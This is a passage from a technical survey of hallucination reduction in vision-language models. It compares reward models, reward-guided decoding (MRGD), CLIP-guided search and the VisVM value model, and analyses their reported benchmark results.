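Gunjal and colleagues introduced an early reward model for hallucinations along with M-HalDetect, the dataset on which Zhang and colleagues later tested PSRD's student. For the dataset, Gunjal and colleagues had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators divided the 16,000 descriptions into accurate passages, inaccurate passages and analysis, which covers interpretations such as that a snowboarder seems to be enjoying the weather. If only an object's size was wrong, they could mark just the word describing the size.

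The reward model is InstructBLIP with a classifier in place of the layer that predicts the next token. It processes a description in one pass and classifies each sentence at its end. In training, a sentence counts as inaccurate if any part of it is. A second version classifies each marked passage separately, which raises accuracy from 79.2% to 83.9%, probably because one wrong word no longer makes a whole long sentence count as inaccurate. However, Gunjal and colleagues could not use this version to select new text, because it requires the start and end of each passage, which only the annotators had supplied.

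They used the sentence-level version to choose among finished descriptions sampled from InstructBLIP:

score(description) = average over its sentences of log p(sentence is not hallucinated)

People then checked the results, leaving analysis out of the count:

| Output | Hallucinated share of words |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, greedy decoding | 29% |
| Best of 16 descriptions | 18% |
| Best of 64 descriptions | 13% |
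| Worst of 64 descriptions | 47% |
| InstructBLIP retrained on the same labels | 17% |

The best-of-64 output has 55% fewer hallucinated words than the greedy output. The best-of-16 output has 38% fewer, although Gunjal and colleagues describe this reduction as a halving.

The first version of the reward model classed analysis as accurate and scored it very highly, so it favoured descriptions with more opinion and fewer facts. A scorer that rewards any text without errors will favour text that makes no checkable claims. Gunjal and colleagues solved this problem by making analysis a separate class.

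The averaging can also favor a description with more expected errors. Suppose one description has four sentences that are each 95% likely to be correct and a fifth that is only 10% likely. Its score is (4 × log 0.95 + log 0.10) / 5 ≈ −0.50. A description with five sentences that are each 65% likely to be correct scores higher, at log 0.65 ≈ −0.43, although it should contain 1.75 wrong sentences on average, compared with 1.1 for the first. A program that could replace single sentences would keep the first description's four good sentences and rewrite the fifth.

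Retraining on the same labels removed 41% of the hallucinated words without slowing the model down. Gunjal and colleagues consider choosing among 64 descriptions too slow for practical use and treat it mainly as an estimate of what retraining could achieve. Guided decoding therefore needs another advantage over retraining, such as working with models whose weights can't be changed or letting users adjust the result.

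The errors in M-HalDetect all come from InstructBLIP. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) is larger, with 150,000 samples and labels for individual tokens, but Shi and colleagues class its hallucinations as injected, so these errors may differ from natural ones.

### AI-made labels for reinforcement learning

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) replaces the annotators with two AI models. ChatGPT breaks each part of a sentence into single claims about objects, attributes and relations. For "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it", the claims are that there is a couch, there is a cat, the couch is red, the couch is velvet, and the cat is lying on the couch. LLaVA-1.5 then checks each claim against the image. If any claim is false, *FGAIF* labels that part of the sentence as hallucinated for that claim's type.

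Unlike PSRD's labels for whole phrases, these labels identify the type of error, and a separate reward model learns each type. All three reward models use the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA architecture and learn from only 3,500 examples.

Jing and Du use these models for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA model so that its responses score higher. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 67% to 36%, and the average score rose from 1.76 to 3.09 out of 6. LLaVA-RLHF-7B, which Sun and colleagues trained on human comparisons of whole responses, hallucinated in 68% of its answers and averaged 2.04.

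Jing and Du take this as an advantage of detailed AI feedback over human feedback. The detail seems to matter more than whether the feedback comes from AI or humans, since a single reward model trained on AI labels for whole responses gave a hallucination rate of 60% and a score of 2.41, much closer to LLaVA-RLHF than to the full method. Removing the object reward model hurt most, raising the hallucination rate from 36% to 56%, compared with 45% without the attribute model and 44% without the relation model.

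Three scorers of this size would add a lot of computation to decoding for a model half as large, but in reinforcement learning they run only during training.

### MRGD's hallucination score

*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, by Oscar Mañas and colleagues (2025), uses preference data to guide decoding. Its method, MRGD, combines two scores: r_hal, which is high when a text is free of hallucinated objects, and r_rec, which is high when the text mentions many of the objects in the image. Users set the balance between them for each caption. For example, someone with impaired vision may want as few errors as possible, while someone producing training captions may accept a few errors to get more detail.

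The hallucination score comes from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and an added layer that turns its final output vector into one number. Mañas and colleagues considered CLIP but rejected it because its text encoder cannot process the longer responses found in preference data. Unlike PSRD's student, which scores each phrase alone, PaliGemma can score a new sentence together with everything before it, so it can resolve references such as "it" or "the other one".

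The training pairs come from four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human comparisons of responses |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | Human corrections of responses |
| POVID | 17,000 | Correct responses and copies into which GPT-4V inserted hallucinations |
| SugarCrepe | 7,500 | Correct captions and slightly altered ones, from a benchmark |

Mañas and colleagues use 80% of each dataset for training and draw about equally from all four in every batch. Zhang and colleagues correctly object that MRGD depends on extensive external annotation, but more than half of these pairs did not require a person to compare or correct two responses.

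For a pair with scores r⁺ for the better response and r⁻ for the worse one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + (r⁺ − 1)² + (r⁻)²

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The first term comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores. It treats σ(r⁺ − r⁻) as the probability that the first response is better. According to *MSRL* (2026), models trained in this way are one of the two main kinds of multimodal reward model. The other kind writes out its verdict as text.

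The Bradley–Terry term depends only on the difference between the scores, so 0.8 and 0.3 give the same value as 5.8 and 5.3. MRGD needs r_hal to have a fixed scale because it adds r_hal to a second score. The two squared terms fix the scale by pulling the better response's score towards 1 and the worse one's towards 0. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.474 + 0.04 + 0.09 ≈ 0.60.

The squared terms are zero when the scores are exactly 1 and 0, but the first term still pushes the scores apart, so the loss for a single pair is lowest at about 1.11 and −0.11. Mañas and colleagues' worked example fits this well, with r_hal values of 1.14 and 1.08 for the selected sentences and −0.15 and −0.17 for two of the rejected ones.

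Training takes about nine minutes on eight H100 GPUs because it makes one pass through the data and updates a small set of added weights instead of the model's three billion weights.

### The recall score

The second score needs no training and combines existing tools. OWLv2, an object detector, lists the objects in the image. A grammar tool picks out the nouns in the caption. A third model, Sentence-BERT, turns the nouns and the detected objects into vectors, and a noun counts as a match if its similarity to any detected object is above 0.5:

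r_rec = number of matching nouns in the caption / number of detected objects

These tools make many mistakes. On COCO, the detector has a precision of 63.2% and a recall of 55.8%, and the noun finder has 67.0% and 54.5%. The formula also differs from true coverage because it counts nouns in the caption, not the objects they refer to. A caption that mentions both a "sofa" and a "couch" could get two matches for one piece of furniture.

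The similarity threshold also lets some wrong nouns count if they are close in meaning to something in the image. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the response-level hallucination rate on AMBER from 25.4% to 22.3%, while coverage rose slightly, from 60.8% to 61.2%. The default of 0.5 therefore seems too lenient.

r_rec does not penalize a sentence for mentioning objects that are not in the image. A sentence that names three real objects and two invented ones scores as high as one that names only the three real ones.

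### One selection step

MRGD combines the two scores with a weight w between 0 and 1:

s = w · r_hal + (1 − w) · r_rec

The base model samples k candidates for the next sentence, 30 in the main experiments. MRGD scores each candidate together with the text so far, keeps the one with the highest s, and repeats this until the selected text ends the caption. It scores only complete sentences because the reward model's score also depends on how well-formed the text is, so a half-finished word could lower the score of an accurate description.

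Take the photograph with a dog, sofa, cushion, lamp, rug, window, book and clock. Suppose that the detector finds all eight objects and that the caption so far is "A dog lies on a sofa." The base model proposes three continuations, here with invented values of r_hal:

| Next sentence | r_hal | r_rec | s at w = 1 | s at w = 0.5 | s at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog looks relaxed. | 0.95 | 2/8 = 0.25 | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.25 |
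| A lamp and a clock stand near the window. | 0.85 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 0.85 | **0.74** | 0.63 |
| A cat sits on a cushion by a lamp, a rug and a book. | 0.20 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.48 | **0.75** |

At w = 1, MRGD picks the safest sentence, which adds no new object. At w = 0.5, it picks the sentence that names the lamp, clock and window. It makes the same choice for any w between about 0.16 and 0.79, so the exact setting often makes no difference. At w = 0, it picks the sentence with the invented cat, because that sentence also names four real objects.

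How much an additional object counts depends on the number n of detected objects. A sentence with one more match beats a cleaner sentence if the drop in r_hal is less than

(1 − w) / (w · n)

At w = 0.5, this limit is 1/n. Mañas and colleagues found an average of 9.9 detected objects in AMBER images and 21.4 in COCO images, so the limit is about 0.10 on AMBER and 0.05 on COCO, and the same w gives recall less influence on COCO. Dividing by n is natural for a recall score, but users cannot expect one setting to have the same effect on a simple photograph and a crowded one.

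### Results for LLaVA-1.5

Mañas and colleagues tested MRGD with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images and on AMBER:

| Setting | CHAIR (COCO) | CHAIR (AMBER) | Response-level rate (COCO) | Response-level rate (AMBER) | Coverage (COCO) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05% | 7.6% | 48.94% | 31.8% | 81.30% | 49.3% |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 4.53% | 3.4% | 18.19% | 15.9% | 76.04% | 52.4% |
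| MRGD, w = 0.75 | 4.76% | 3.2% | 19.28% | 17.3% | 76.84% | 56.7% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 4.4% | 22.54% | 25.4% | 78.63% | 60.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 6.5% | 32.63% | 37.7% | 81.56% | 63.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 24.20% | 14.8% | 73.42% | 65.0% | 85.23% | 64.3% |

With the hallucination score alone, CHAIR on COCO falls by 70% and coverage by 5.3 points, and the captions are slightly longer than those from greedy decoding. On AMBER, CHAIR falls by 55% while coverage rises by 3.1 points, so the improvement there does not come from describing less of the image.

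Lowering w from 1 to 0.75 gives recall a little weight, which raises AMBER coverage by 4.3 points and slightly lowers CHAIR. At w = 0.25, CHAIR on COCO is still half that of greedy decoding, with no loss of coverage. On AMBER, however, the same setting raises the response-level hallucination rate, which penalises fuller captions, above that of greedy decoding.

One published example of the effect uses a photograph of an otter beside two frisbees. With greedy decoding, the animal is a brown bear in the caption. At w = 1, the caption has a black otter and two circular objects, one yellow and one pink. At w = 0, it has a river otter and frisbees, but also a boat that is not in the photograph.

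Other approaches lowered CHAIR much less in these experiments, or raised it. Asking LLaVA-1.5 for an accurate, objective description only lowered CHAIR on COCO to 13.50%. Beam search with 30 beams raised it to 15.68%, so a wide search does not help if it only looks for more probable text. VCD also had a higher CHAIR than greedy decoding on both benchmarks.

LLaVA-RLHF also did slightly worse than greedy LLaVA-1.5, with a CHAIR of 16.09% on COCO, although its human comparisons are part of MRGD's training data. Mañas and colleagues point out that Sun and colleagues had tested LLaVA-RLHF on questions, not captions. The comparison with MRGD does not isolate the benefit of using preference data at decoding time, because MRGD also trains on three other datasets.

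Some retrained models hallucinate less than MRGD. Zhang and colleagues list an AMBER CHAIR of 2.1% and a response-level hallucination rate of 13.4% for HSA-DPO, a retrained LLaVA-1.5, though its coverage is lower, at 47.3%, and it cannot favour recall on request. Mañas and colleagues' claim that MRGD consistently surpasses retraining methods does hold for CHAIR on the benchmarks in their own comparison.

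On AMBER, MRGD with LLaVA-1.5-7B at w = 1 does better than PSRD on all three measures: 3.4% against 3.9% for CHAIR, 52.4% against 48.2% for coverage, and 15.9% against 20.1% for the response-level hallucination rate. PSRD therefore does not have the lowest hallucination rates among decoding methods on this benchmark, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues report. They list MRGD under LLaVA-1.5-7B with a CHAIR of 4.4%, coverage of 62.5% and a response-level rate of 21.9%, but those are its results for SmolVLM-2 at w = 0.5.

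### When only recall counts

Using r_rec alone (w = 0) instead of w = 0.25 raises coverage on AMBER by only half a point but more than doubles CHAIR. On COCO, it triples CHAIR to 24.20%, well above the 15.05% of greedy decoding.

Part of this rise is expected from the formula, because with 30 sentences to choose from and no penalty for hallucinations, MRGD tends to pick the sentence with the most nouns. But MRGD also samples from LLaVA-1.5 at a temperature of 1.0, which may produce more errors than greedy decoding. With Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2, which Mañas and colleagues sampled at 0.2, CHAIR at w = 0 is only about one point higher than with greedy decoding on COCO. Those models also hallucinate less, so the difference may not be due to temperature alone. Picking among LLaVA-1.5's samples at random would show how much of the rise comes from sampling, and would also be a fairer baseline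 for the other settings.

The choice of detector also affects the trade-off. Mañas and colleagues replaced OWLv2, which can look for any kind of object, with DETR, which is usually trained on COCO's object categories. At w = 0.5, coverage on COCO rose from 78.63% to 82.04%, higher than with greedy decoding, with almost no change in CHAIR. On AMBER, coverage fell from 60.8% to 53.5%. A recall score thus mainly rewards mentioning objects that its detector can find, so a good result on COCO may not carry over to other objects.

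### Other base models

Because the reward models need only an image and text, Mañas and colleagues could use them with two newer models without retraining. Llama-3.2-Vision has 11 billion parameters and had already gone through preference training that included examples about image content. SmolVLM-2 has 2.2 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model that guides it.

| Base model | Setting | CHAIR (COCO) | Coverage (COCO) | CHAIR (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
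|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Greedy | 5.82% | 71.45% | 6.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | w = 1 | 4.38% | 69.54% | 4.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | w = 0.5 | 4.76% | 71.47% | 4.8% | 68.9% |
| SmolVLM-2 | Greedy | 6.06% | 70.17% | 5.3% | 58.4% |
| SmolVLM-2 | w = 1 | 4.32% | 68.04% | 3.8% | 58.7% |
| SmolVLM-2 | w = 0.5 | 4.98% | 69.93% | 4.4% | 62.5% |

At w = 1, CHAIR falls by 25% to 33%, less than half the reduction for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO. These models hallucinate less to begin with, so there is less to correct. The lower temperature probably also limits the reduction, since 30 similar sentences give the reward model less choice. On AMBER, both models have lower CHAIR and higher coverage at w = 0.5 than with greedy decoding. PSRD, by contrast, reduced LLaVA-NeXT-7B's coverage by almost a fifth.

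On COCO, all three base models reach nearly the same CHAIR at w = 1, between 4.3% and 4.6%, even though LLaVA-1.5 starts at 15.05% and the others at about 6%. This could be close to the limit of what this reward model can detect. It could also reflect objects missing from COCO's labels, which would make some correct mentions count as errors under any method. Either way, a base model with a CHAIR already below 4% on COCO might gain little from MRGD.

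### How accurate the reward model has to be

Mañas and colleagues measured how often r_hal is higher for the better of two responses, where guessing would give 50%. It was higher in 82.05% of pairs held out from the training datasets, and in 67.68% of 5,000 examples from VLFeedback, a dataset of AI-judged responses that was not used in training.

The lower figure better indicates how the model performs on unfamiliar text, but it may understate how well the model detects hallucinations, because VLFeedback's judgements also cover helpfulness. Newer reward models are not always more accurate. On the hallucination part of another test, VL-RewardBench, *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 50.5%, 65.3% and 79.8% for three seven-billion-parameter models, and 67.6% for GPT-4o.

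It may seem surprising that such a fallible scorer can remove 70% of hallucinated mentions. Choosing among many candidates explains a good part of it. Suppose that the scores and the true quality of sentences follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The score then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

An accuracy of 67.68% corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.53. The highest of 30 scores is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen sentence should be about 0.53 × 2.04 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations better than an average one. With an accuracy of 82.05%, the gain would be about 1.7 standard deviations. This model is rough, because VLFeedback pairs the best response with the worst, and such pairs are easier to rank than random ones. But it shows that a scorer can misrank about a third of pairs and still improve a caption considerably, since it chooses again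 at every sentence.

A scorer not trained on preference data also helps, though less. Mañas and colleagues replaced PaliGemma with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, which makes MRGD resemble CLIP-Guided Decoding. At w = 1, CHAIR was 7.19% on COCO and 6.0% on AMBER, compared with 4.53% and 3.4% for the trained PaliGemma. The response-level rate on AMBER fell only from 31.8% to 30.1%. Besides lacking that training, SigLIP is much smaller, and because it accepts only 64 tokens, it scored the newest sentence without the text before it.

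### More data, worse results

Mañas and colleagues also tried adding RLAIF-V, a set of 83,000 pairs with labels from open AI models. It is more than twice as large as the original four datasets combined. They tested the resulting reward models at w = 0.5:

| Training data | CHAIR (COCO) | Coverage (COCO) | CHAIR (AMBER) | Response-level rate (AMBER) | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four datasets | 5.34% | 78.63% | 4.4% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
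| With RLAIF-V added | 7.83% | 77.54% | 6.3% | 33.2% | 57.1% |
| With RLAIF-V added and POVID removed | 8.17% | 79.03% | 5.1% | 29.3% | 59.9% |

Adding RLAIF-V raised CHAIR by almost half on both benchmarks and lowered coverage. If Mañas and colleagues still sampled equally from every dataset, RLAIF-V made up only about a fifth of each batch, so its size alone would not explain the worse results. They conclude that the data mix must be chosen carefully but do not identify what in RLAIF-V caused the decline.

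They also say that removing POVID made results worse, but the model without POVID did better on all three AMBER measures than the model trained on all five datasets, and slightly worse on CHAIR for COCO. They removed POVID only after adding RLAIF-V, so the experiment does not show what would happen without POVID in the original mix.

AI-made labels can still be suitable for training reward models. POVID's errors come from GPT-4V, and both FGAIF and PSRD train useful reward models on judgements by LLaVA-1.5. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the RLAIF-V project's version of LLaVA-1.5, retrained with AI feedback, has an AMBER CHAIR of 2.9%, lower than MRGD's 3.4% at w = 1. One possible explanation is that the pairs in RLAIF-V differ in ways that are useful for retraining but hard for a three-billion-parameter scorer to recognise. Testing this would require measuring each reward model's accuracy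 on sentences with human labels, including M-HalDetect's.

Switching to a newer backbone, PaliGemma 2, made little difference. CHAIR was 5.88% on COCO and 4.1% on AMBER, compared with 5.34% and 4.4% with the original backbone.

### Time per caption

On an A100 graphics card, average times for LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Method | CHAIR (COCO) | Time per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05% | 1.35 s |
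| MRGD, 10 candidates | 5.76% | 6.79 s |
| MRGD, 30 candidates | 4.53% | 14.78 s |
| Beam search, 30 beams | 15.68% | 15.14 s |

With 30 candidates, MRGD generates about 30 times as much text as greedy decoding but takes only 11 times as long, because the GPU can generate many candidates in parallel. With 10 candidates, it takes five times as long as greedy decoding and already achieves 88% of the reduction in CHAIR. Beam search ran on different software, so its time is less comparable.

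These ratios apply to a card that works on one caption at a time. A busy server can use its parallel capacity to write captions for many users at once. MRGD would then compete with those captions for capacity, and its ratio would move closer to the full 30 times.

Selecting each sentence also takes less computation than choosing among finished captions. On COCO, MRGD with five candidates per sentence had a lower CHAIR score than choosing the best of 30 complete captions, and it generated a sixth as much text. The reward model runs more often when it scores every sentence, but each score takes a single pass through a model less than half the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

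## Search guided by CLIP similarity and by predicted future quality: VisVM and ViMaR

CLIP-Guided Decoding, introduced in *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024), ranks candidate sentences with a CLIP-type model without further training, so it uses no labels, whereas MRGD's reward model learns from tens of thousands of labelled pairs. VisVM and its successor ViMaR also use CLIP similarity, but to train a large model that predicts how well the rest of the caption will match the image.

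### Ranking sentences with an untrained CLIP model

Deng and colleagues first compared two ways of spotting hallucinated sentences in captions by LLaVA-1.5 and two other models: the probability the model had given the sentence and the sentence's CLIP similarity to the image. CLIP similarity worked better, especially late in the caption. It also changed less between COCO and NoCaps, which includes photographs of objects outside COCO's categories. The models gave their own text higher probabilities on COCO, probably because they had trained on it.

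CLIP-Guided Decoding combines the two measures. For a partial caption c with t sentences, the score is

F(c) = (1 − α) · (average log-probability per token) + α · (1/t) · [cos(image, s₁) + … + cos(image, s_t)]

The default α of 0.99 gives the base model's probabilities very little influence. A candidate whose average cosine is 0.01 higher than another's can still score higher when its average log-probability is up to 0.99 lower, which makes its tokens about 2.7 times less probable on average.

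The program keeps the N best partial captions, samples M next sentences for each, and again keeps the N best results. With the default of three for both, it chooses three partial captions out of nine at every step. It only ranks candidates and has no threshold to pass, which may be why untrained CLIP works well here after doing poorly in PSRD's search. Deng and colleagues used SigLIP, a newer model of the CLIP type, to guide LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO:

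| Method | CHAIR | Response-level rate | Time per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 13.1% | 44.7% | 3.8 s |
| VCD | 12.5% | 44.6% | 7.3 s |
| CLIP-guided, N = 1, M = 3 | 9.9% | 37.7% | 7.1 s |
| CLIP-guided, N = 3, M = 3 | 8.1% | 29.7% | 19.1 s |
| CLIP-guided, N = 3, M = 5 | 6.8% | 28.4% | 29.8 s |

Choosing among three sentences at a time lowers CHAIR by a quarter and takes no longer than VCD. With the default settings, CHAIR falls by 38%, while coverage falls only from 81.3% to 79.0%. On NoCaps images with unfamiliar objects, CHAIR falls by 37%. The reduction comes entirely from CLIP, because CHAIR on COCO was 13.3% when the score used only the base model's probabilities.

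The method even works with the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its image encoder, reaching a CHAIR of 8.8%. The encoder evidently captures information that would prevent many of LLaVA-1.5's errors. Deng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damages the link between vision and language. But LLaVA-1.5 contains only the image half of CLIP, so the scorer also adds a text encoder trained to match those image vectors.

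On MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, CLIP guidance improved most abilities, including recognising objects and reading text, but worsened spatial awareness. Deng and colleagues attribute the decline to CLIP's poor handling of relations.

### What an immediate score misses

A sentence can match the image and still make later errors more likely. "A dog relaxes in a living room" may be true, but the model may then mention a television the image doesn't show, because living rooms usually have one. CLIP-Guided Decoding partly protects against this because a partial caption can drop out of the best three if its next sentence matches the image poorly, but by then the other two may have the same problem.

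The benefit of foresight depends on why later sentences contain hallucinations. In all three models that Deng and colleagues examined, hallucinations became more common towards the end of the caption. The increase remained when they counted only the first hallucination in each caption, so later errors cannot all be consequences of earlier ones. This count understates the increase because it divides by all captions that reach a given sentence, including those that already contain a hallucination and so cannot have another first one. They suggest that attention to the image fades as the text grows. If it fades regardless of what the model has written, choosing a different sentence early on will not prevent the resulting errors.

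### Learning to predict the rest of the caption

VisVM, short for Vision Value Model, comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*. It treats a caption as a series of steps, each one sentence long. The reward r for a sentence is its CLIP similarity to the image. The value V of a sentence is its own reward plus the rewards expected from the sentences after it, with less weight on more distant ones:

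V(s₁) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.9. One could estimate V by completing the caption many times from each sentence and averaging the totals. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, needs only pairs of neighbouring sentences. The model learns to predict

target = r(current sentence) + γ · V(next sentence)

where V(next sentence) is its own present estimate. The training loss is the squared difference between the prediction and this target. If a sentence often leads to errors three sentences later, the low rewards first reduce the value of the sentence just before the errors, then the value of the one before that, and so on back.

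Suppose that a caption has two sentences and the photograph shows a dog on a sofa with a cushion and a lamp, but no television or person. The scores and probabilities are invented:

| First sentence | r₁ | Possible second sentence | Probability | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog relaxes in a living room. | 0.30 | A television stands in the corner. | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| | | A lamp stands behind the sofa. | 0.5 | 0.26 |
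| A dog lies next to a cushion. | 0.28 | A person sits nearby. | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| | | A lamp stands behind the sofa. | 0.9 | 0.26 |

The expected second reward is 0.21 after the living-room sentence and 0.25 after the cushion sentence:

V(living room) = 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.489

V(cushion) = 0.28 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.505

The living-room sentence has the higher immediate score but the cushion sentence has the higher value, although both are true. In training, the living-room sentence has a target of 0.444 when the sentence about the television follows it and 0.534 when the one about the lamp does. Squared error pulls the prediction towards their average, 0.489. During decoding, the model predicts this number from the image and the first sentence, without generating a second.

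Wang, Yang and colleagues give an example using a photograph of traffic lights taken through a rainy windscreen. CLIP gives the top score to an opening about a street intersection with traffic lights, and the resulting caption gets the colour of some lights wrong. VisVM gives the top score to an opening about the rain, and the caption later mentions the drops on the windscreen and a church. They selected this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

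In that example, VisVM's chosen sentence had a value of 2.27, while the highest CLIP score among the candidates was 0.26. A value of 2.27 is surprisingly high, since even nine sentences with a reward of 0.26 each would give a discounted total of only 1.59. The value is probably so high because every training example has a next sentence, so the model never learns that captions end. Its predictions would then settle at around ten times a typical reward, which is the total for an endless caption with γ = 0.9. Not learning that captions end may help. All the rewards are positive, so a model that could predict the end of a caption would favour sentences that make it longer.

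### A small teacher and a large student

In VisVM, a small encoder supplies the rewards and a seven-billion-parameter model learns from them, which reverses the direction of PSRD's distillation. The larger model starts as a copy of the base model (LLaVA-Next-7B in the main experiments) with an extra layer that outputs one number.

A large student makes sense for this task because it must predict what the base model will write next, and a copy of the base model already has the same tendencies. But its measure of quality is still CLIP similarity. If CLIP cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one, even a large student cannot learn the difference from these rewards.

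The training data come from 9,215 COCO images. The base model generated five descriptions of each image, using greedy decoding and several temperatures, and these yielded about 378,000 pairs of neighbouring sentences. Training took 50 hours on eight A100 cards, or 400 card-hours. PSRD's student took 60 card-hours and MRGD's reward model just over one, though on different cards. Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained a new value model for each base model.

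The value model's size also matters during decoding, because the model needs memory for another seven billion parameters and has to process every candidate sentence. Deria, Dukre and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment*, timed LLaVA-Next-7B on an RTX A6000 card. A caption took 62 seconds with greedy decoding, 286 with CLIP-guided search and 462 with VisVM, so search took about 60% longer with the large scorer than with the small one.

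Wang, Yang and colleagues also compared the GPU hours needed to generate 1,000 captions. CLIP-guided and VisVM-guided search added the fewest hours over greedy decoding. Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations before choosing each sentence, needed about seven times as much computation as VisVM-guided search.

### Does predicting the future help?

In the main comparison, CLIP and VisVM each guided the same search. At every step the base model proposed six sentences, one from greedy decoding and five at different temperatures, and the program kept the one with the highest score. CHAIR and the response-level rate are for 500 COCO images:

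| Base model | Guidance | CHAIR (COCO) | Response-level rate (COCO) | MMHal-Bench score | Coverage (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | None | 5.9% | 32.4% | 2.94 | 63.9% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | CLIP | 5.5% | 28.4% | 2.96 | 66.1% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | VisVM | 4.6% | 26.2% | 3.30 | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 5.5% | 35.0% | 3.12 | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | CLIP-type (SigLIP) | 4.8% | 29.4% | 3.27 | 75.5% |
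| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | VisVM | 3.7% | 27.0% | 3.34 | 76.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 5.2% | 30.8% | 3.27 | 69.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | CLIP | 3.9% | 27.3% | 3.33 | 70.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VisVM | 3.3% | 24.5% | 3.39 | 73.5% |

Both kinds of guidance reduce hallucinations and raise coverage. VisVM's response-level hallucination rate is 2.2 to 2.8 points lower than CLIP's, a difference of 11 to 14 captions out of 500. Each difference alone could be due to chance, but VisVM's rate is lower with all three base models.

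People also preferred VisVM's captions to those from CLIP-guided search. Ten evaluators compared captions of 200 images without knowing which method had produced them. They chose VisVM in 62.4% of cases and CLIP-guided search in 30.9%. GPT-4o chose VisVM in 58.7% of 1,000 comparisons. However, the judges were instructed to reward rich content and imaginative elaboration as well as accuracy, so these win rates do not measure hallucination alone.

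One experiment comes closer to testing foresight. LLaVA-Next-7B generated six opening sentences for each of 500 images. CLIP and VisVM each picked one from the same six, and the base model finished both captions with greedy decoding. The response-level rate was 31.6% after CLIP's choices and 30.9% after VisVM's, a difference of three or four captions. CHAIR was 5.7% and 5.3%, respectively. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that the full search makes this choice at every sentence, so small gains could add up. But one would expect foresight to matter most at the opening sentence, because the rest of the caption follows it.

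VisVM's advantage could also come from scoring the current sentence more accurately. A large model trained on hundreds of thousands of CLIP scores may smooth out some of their random errors. Comparing VisVM with a version trained with γ = 0, which would predict only the current reward, would show how much predicting future rewards adds.

Monte Carlo tree search used plain CLIP scores and no value model, but looked ahead by generating continuations. Its response-level rate was 25.9%, its CHAIR 4.7% and its coverage 67.3%, all about the same as VisVM's. It outperformed the CLIP-guided search, which suggests that looking ahead helps, but it also examined many more candidates. VisVM achieved similar results with a seventh of the computation.

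Search guided by either CLIP or VisVM improved with more candidates per step. VisVM with eight candidates did about as well as CLIP with sixteen, which Wang, Yang and colleagues describe as nearly twice the computational efficiency. But scoring with VisVM takes longer. If the times measured by Deria and colleagues apply and grow in proportion to the number of candidates, the time saved is about 20%.

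For the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisVM mainly improved coverage. CHAIR on COCO was 10.1% without guidance, 8.4% with CLIP and 8.2% with VisVM, while coverage on AMBER was 49.7%, 52.4% and 56.1%, respectively. In the same comparison, VCD lowered the response-level hallucination rate from 46.2% to 33.4%, but Deng and colleagues found that VCD had almost no effect, so the comparison's figures may not all come from the same test conditions.

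### Retraining on the selected captions

A search can also produce training data for the base model. Wang, Yang and colleagues generated one caption for each of the 9,215 images with each search method, then fine-tuned LLaVA-Next-7B on the results:

| Captions used for retraining | CHAIR (COCO) | Response-level rate (COCO) | Answers with hallucinations (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 32.4% | 52% |
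| Greedy decoding | 6.3% | 33.2% | 54% |
| CLIP-guided search | 5.2% | 26.0% | 50% |
| VisVM-guided search | 4.3% | 22.6% | 44% |

Retraining on the model's ordinary captions made it slightly worse, so the improvement comes from how the captions were selected. On COCO, the retrained model hallucinates less without search than the original does with VisVM's guidance (22.6% against 26.2%). On MMHal-Bench, the original with guidance still does better, hallucinating in 39% of answers compared with 44% for the retrained model. The results after retraining do not include coverage, so some of the gain on COCO could come from more cautious captions.

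Wang, Yang and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.8% across all measures, but that figure depends heavily on how they convert CHAIR into a score where higher is better. They subtract it from 10, so a fall from 5.9% to 4.3% counts as a 39% improvement. If they subtracted it from 100, as they do for the response-level rate, the improvement would be 1.7% and the overall average would drop to about 7.5%. On the seven general visual understanding benchmarks, the average gain was 5.5% for LLaVA-Next-7B and 1.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

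### ViMaR: whole captions first, additions second

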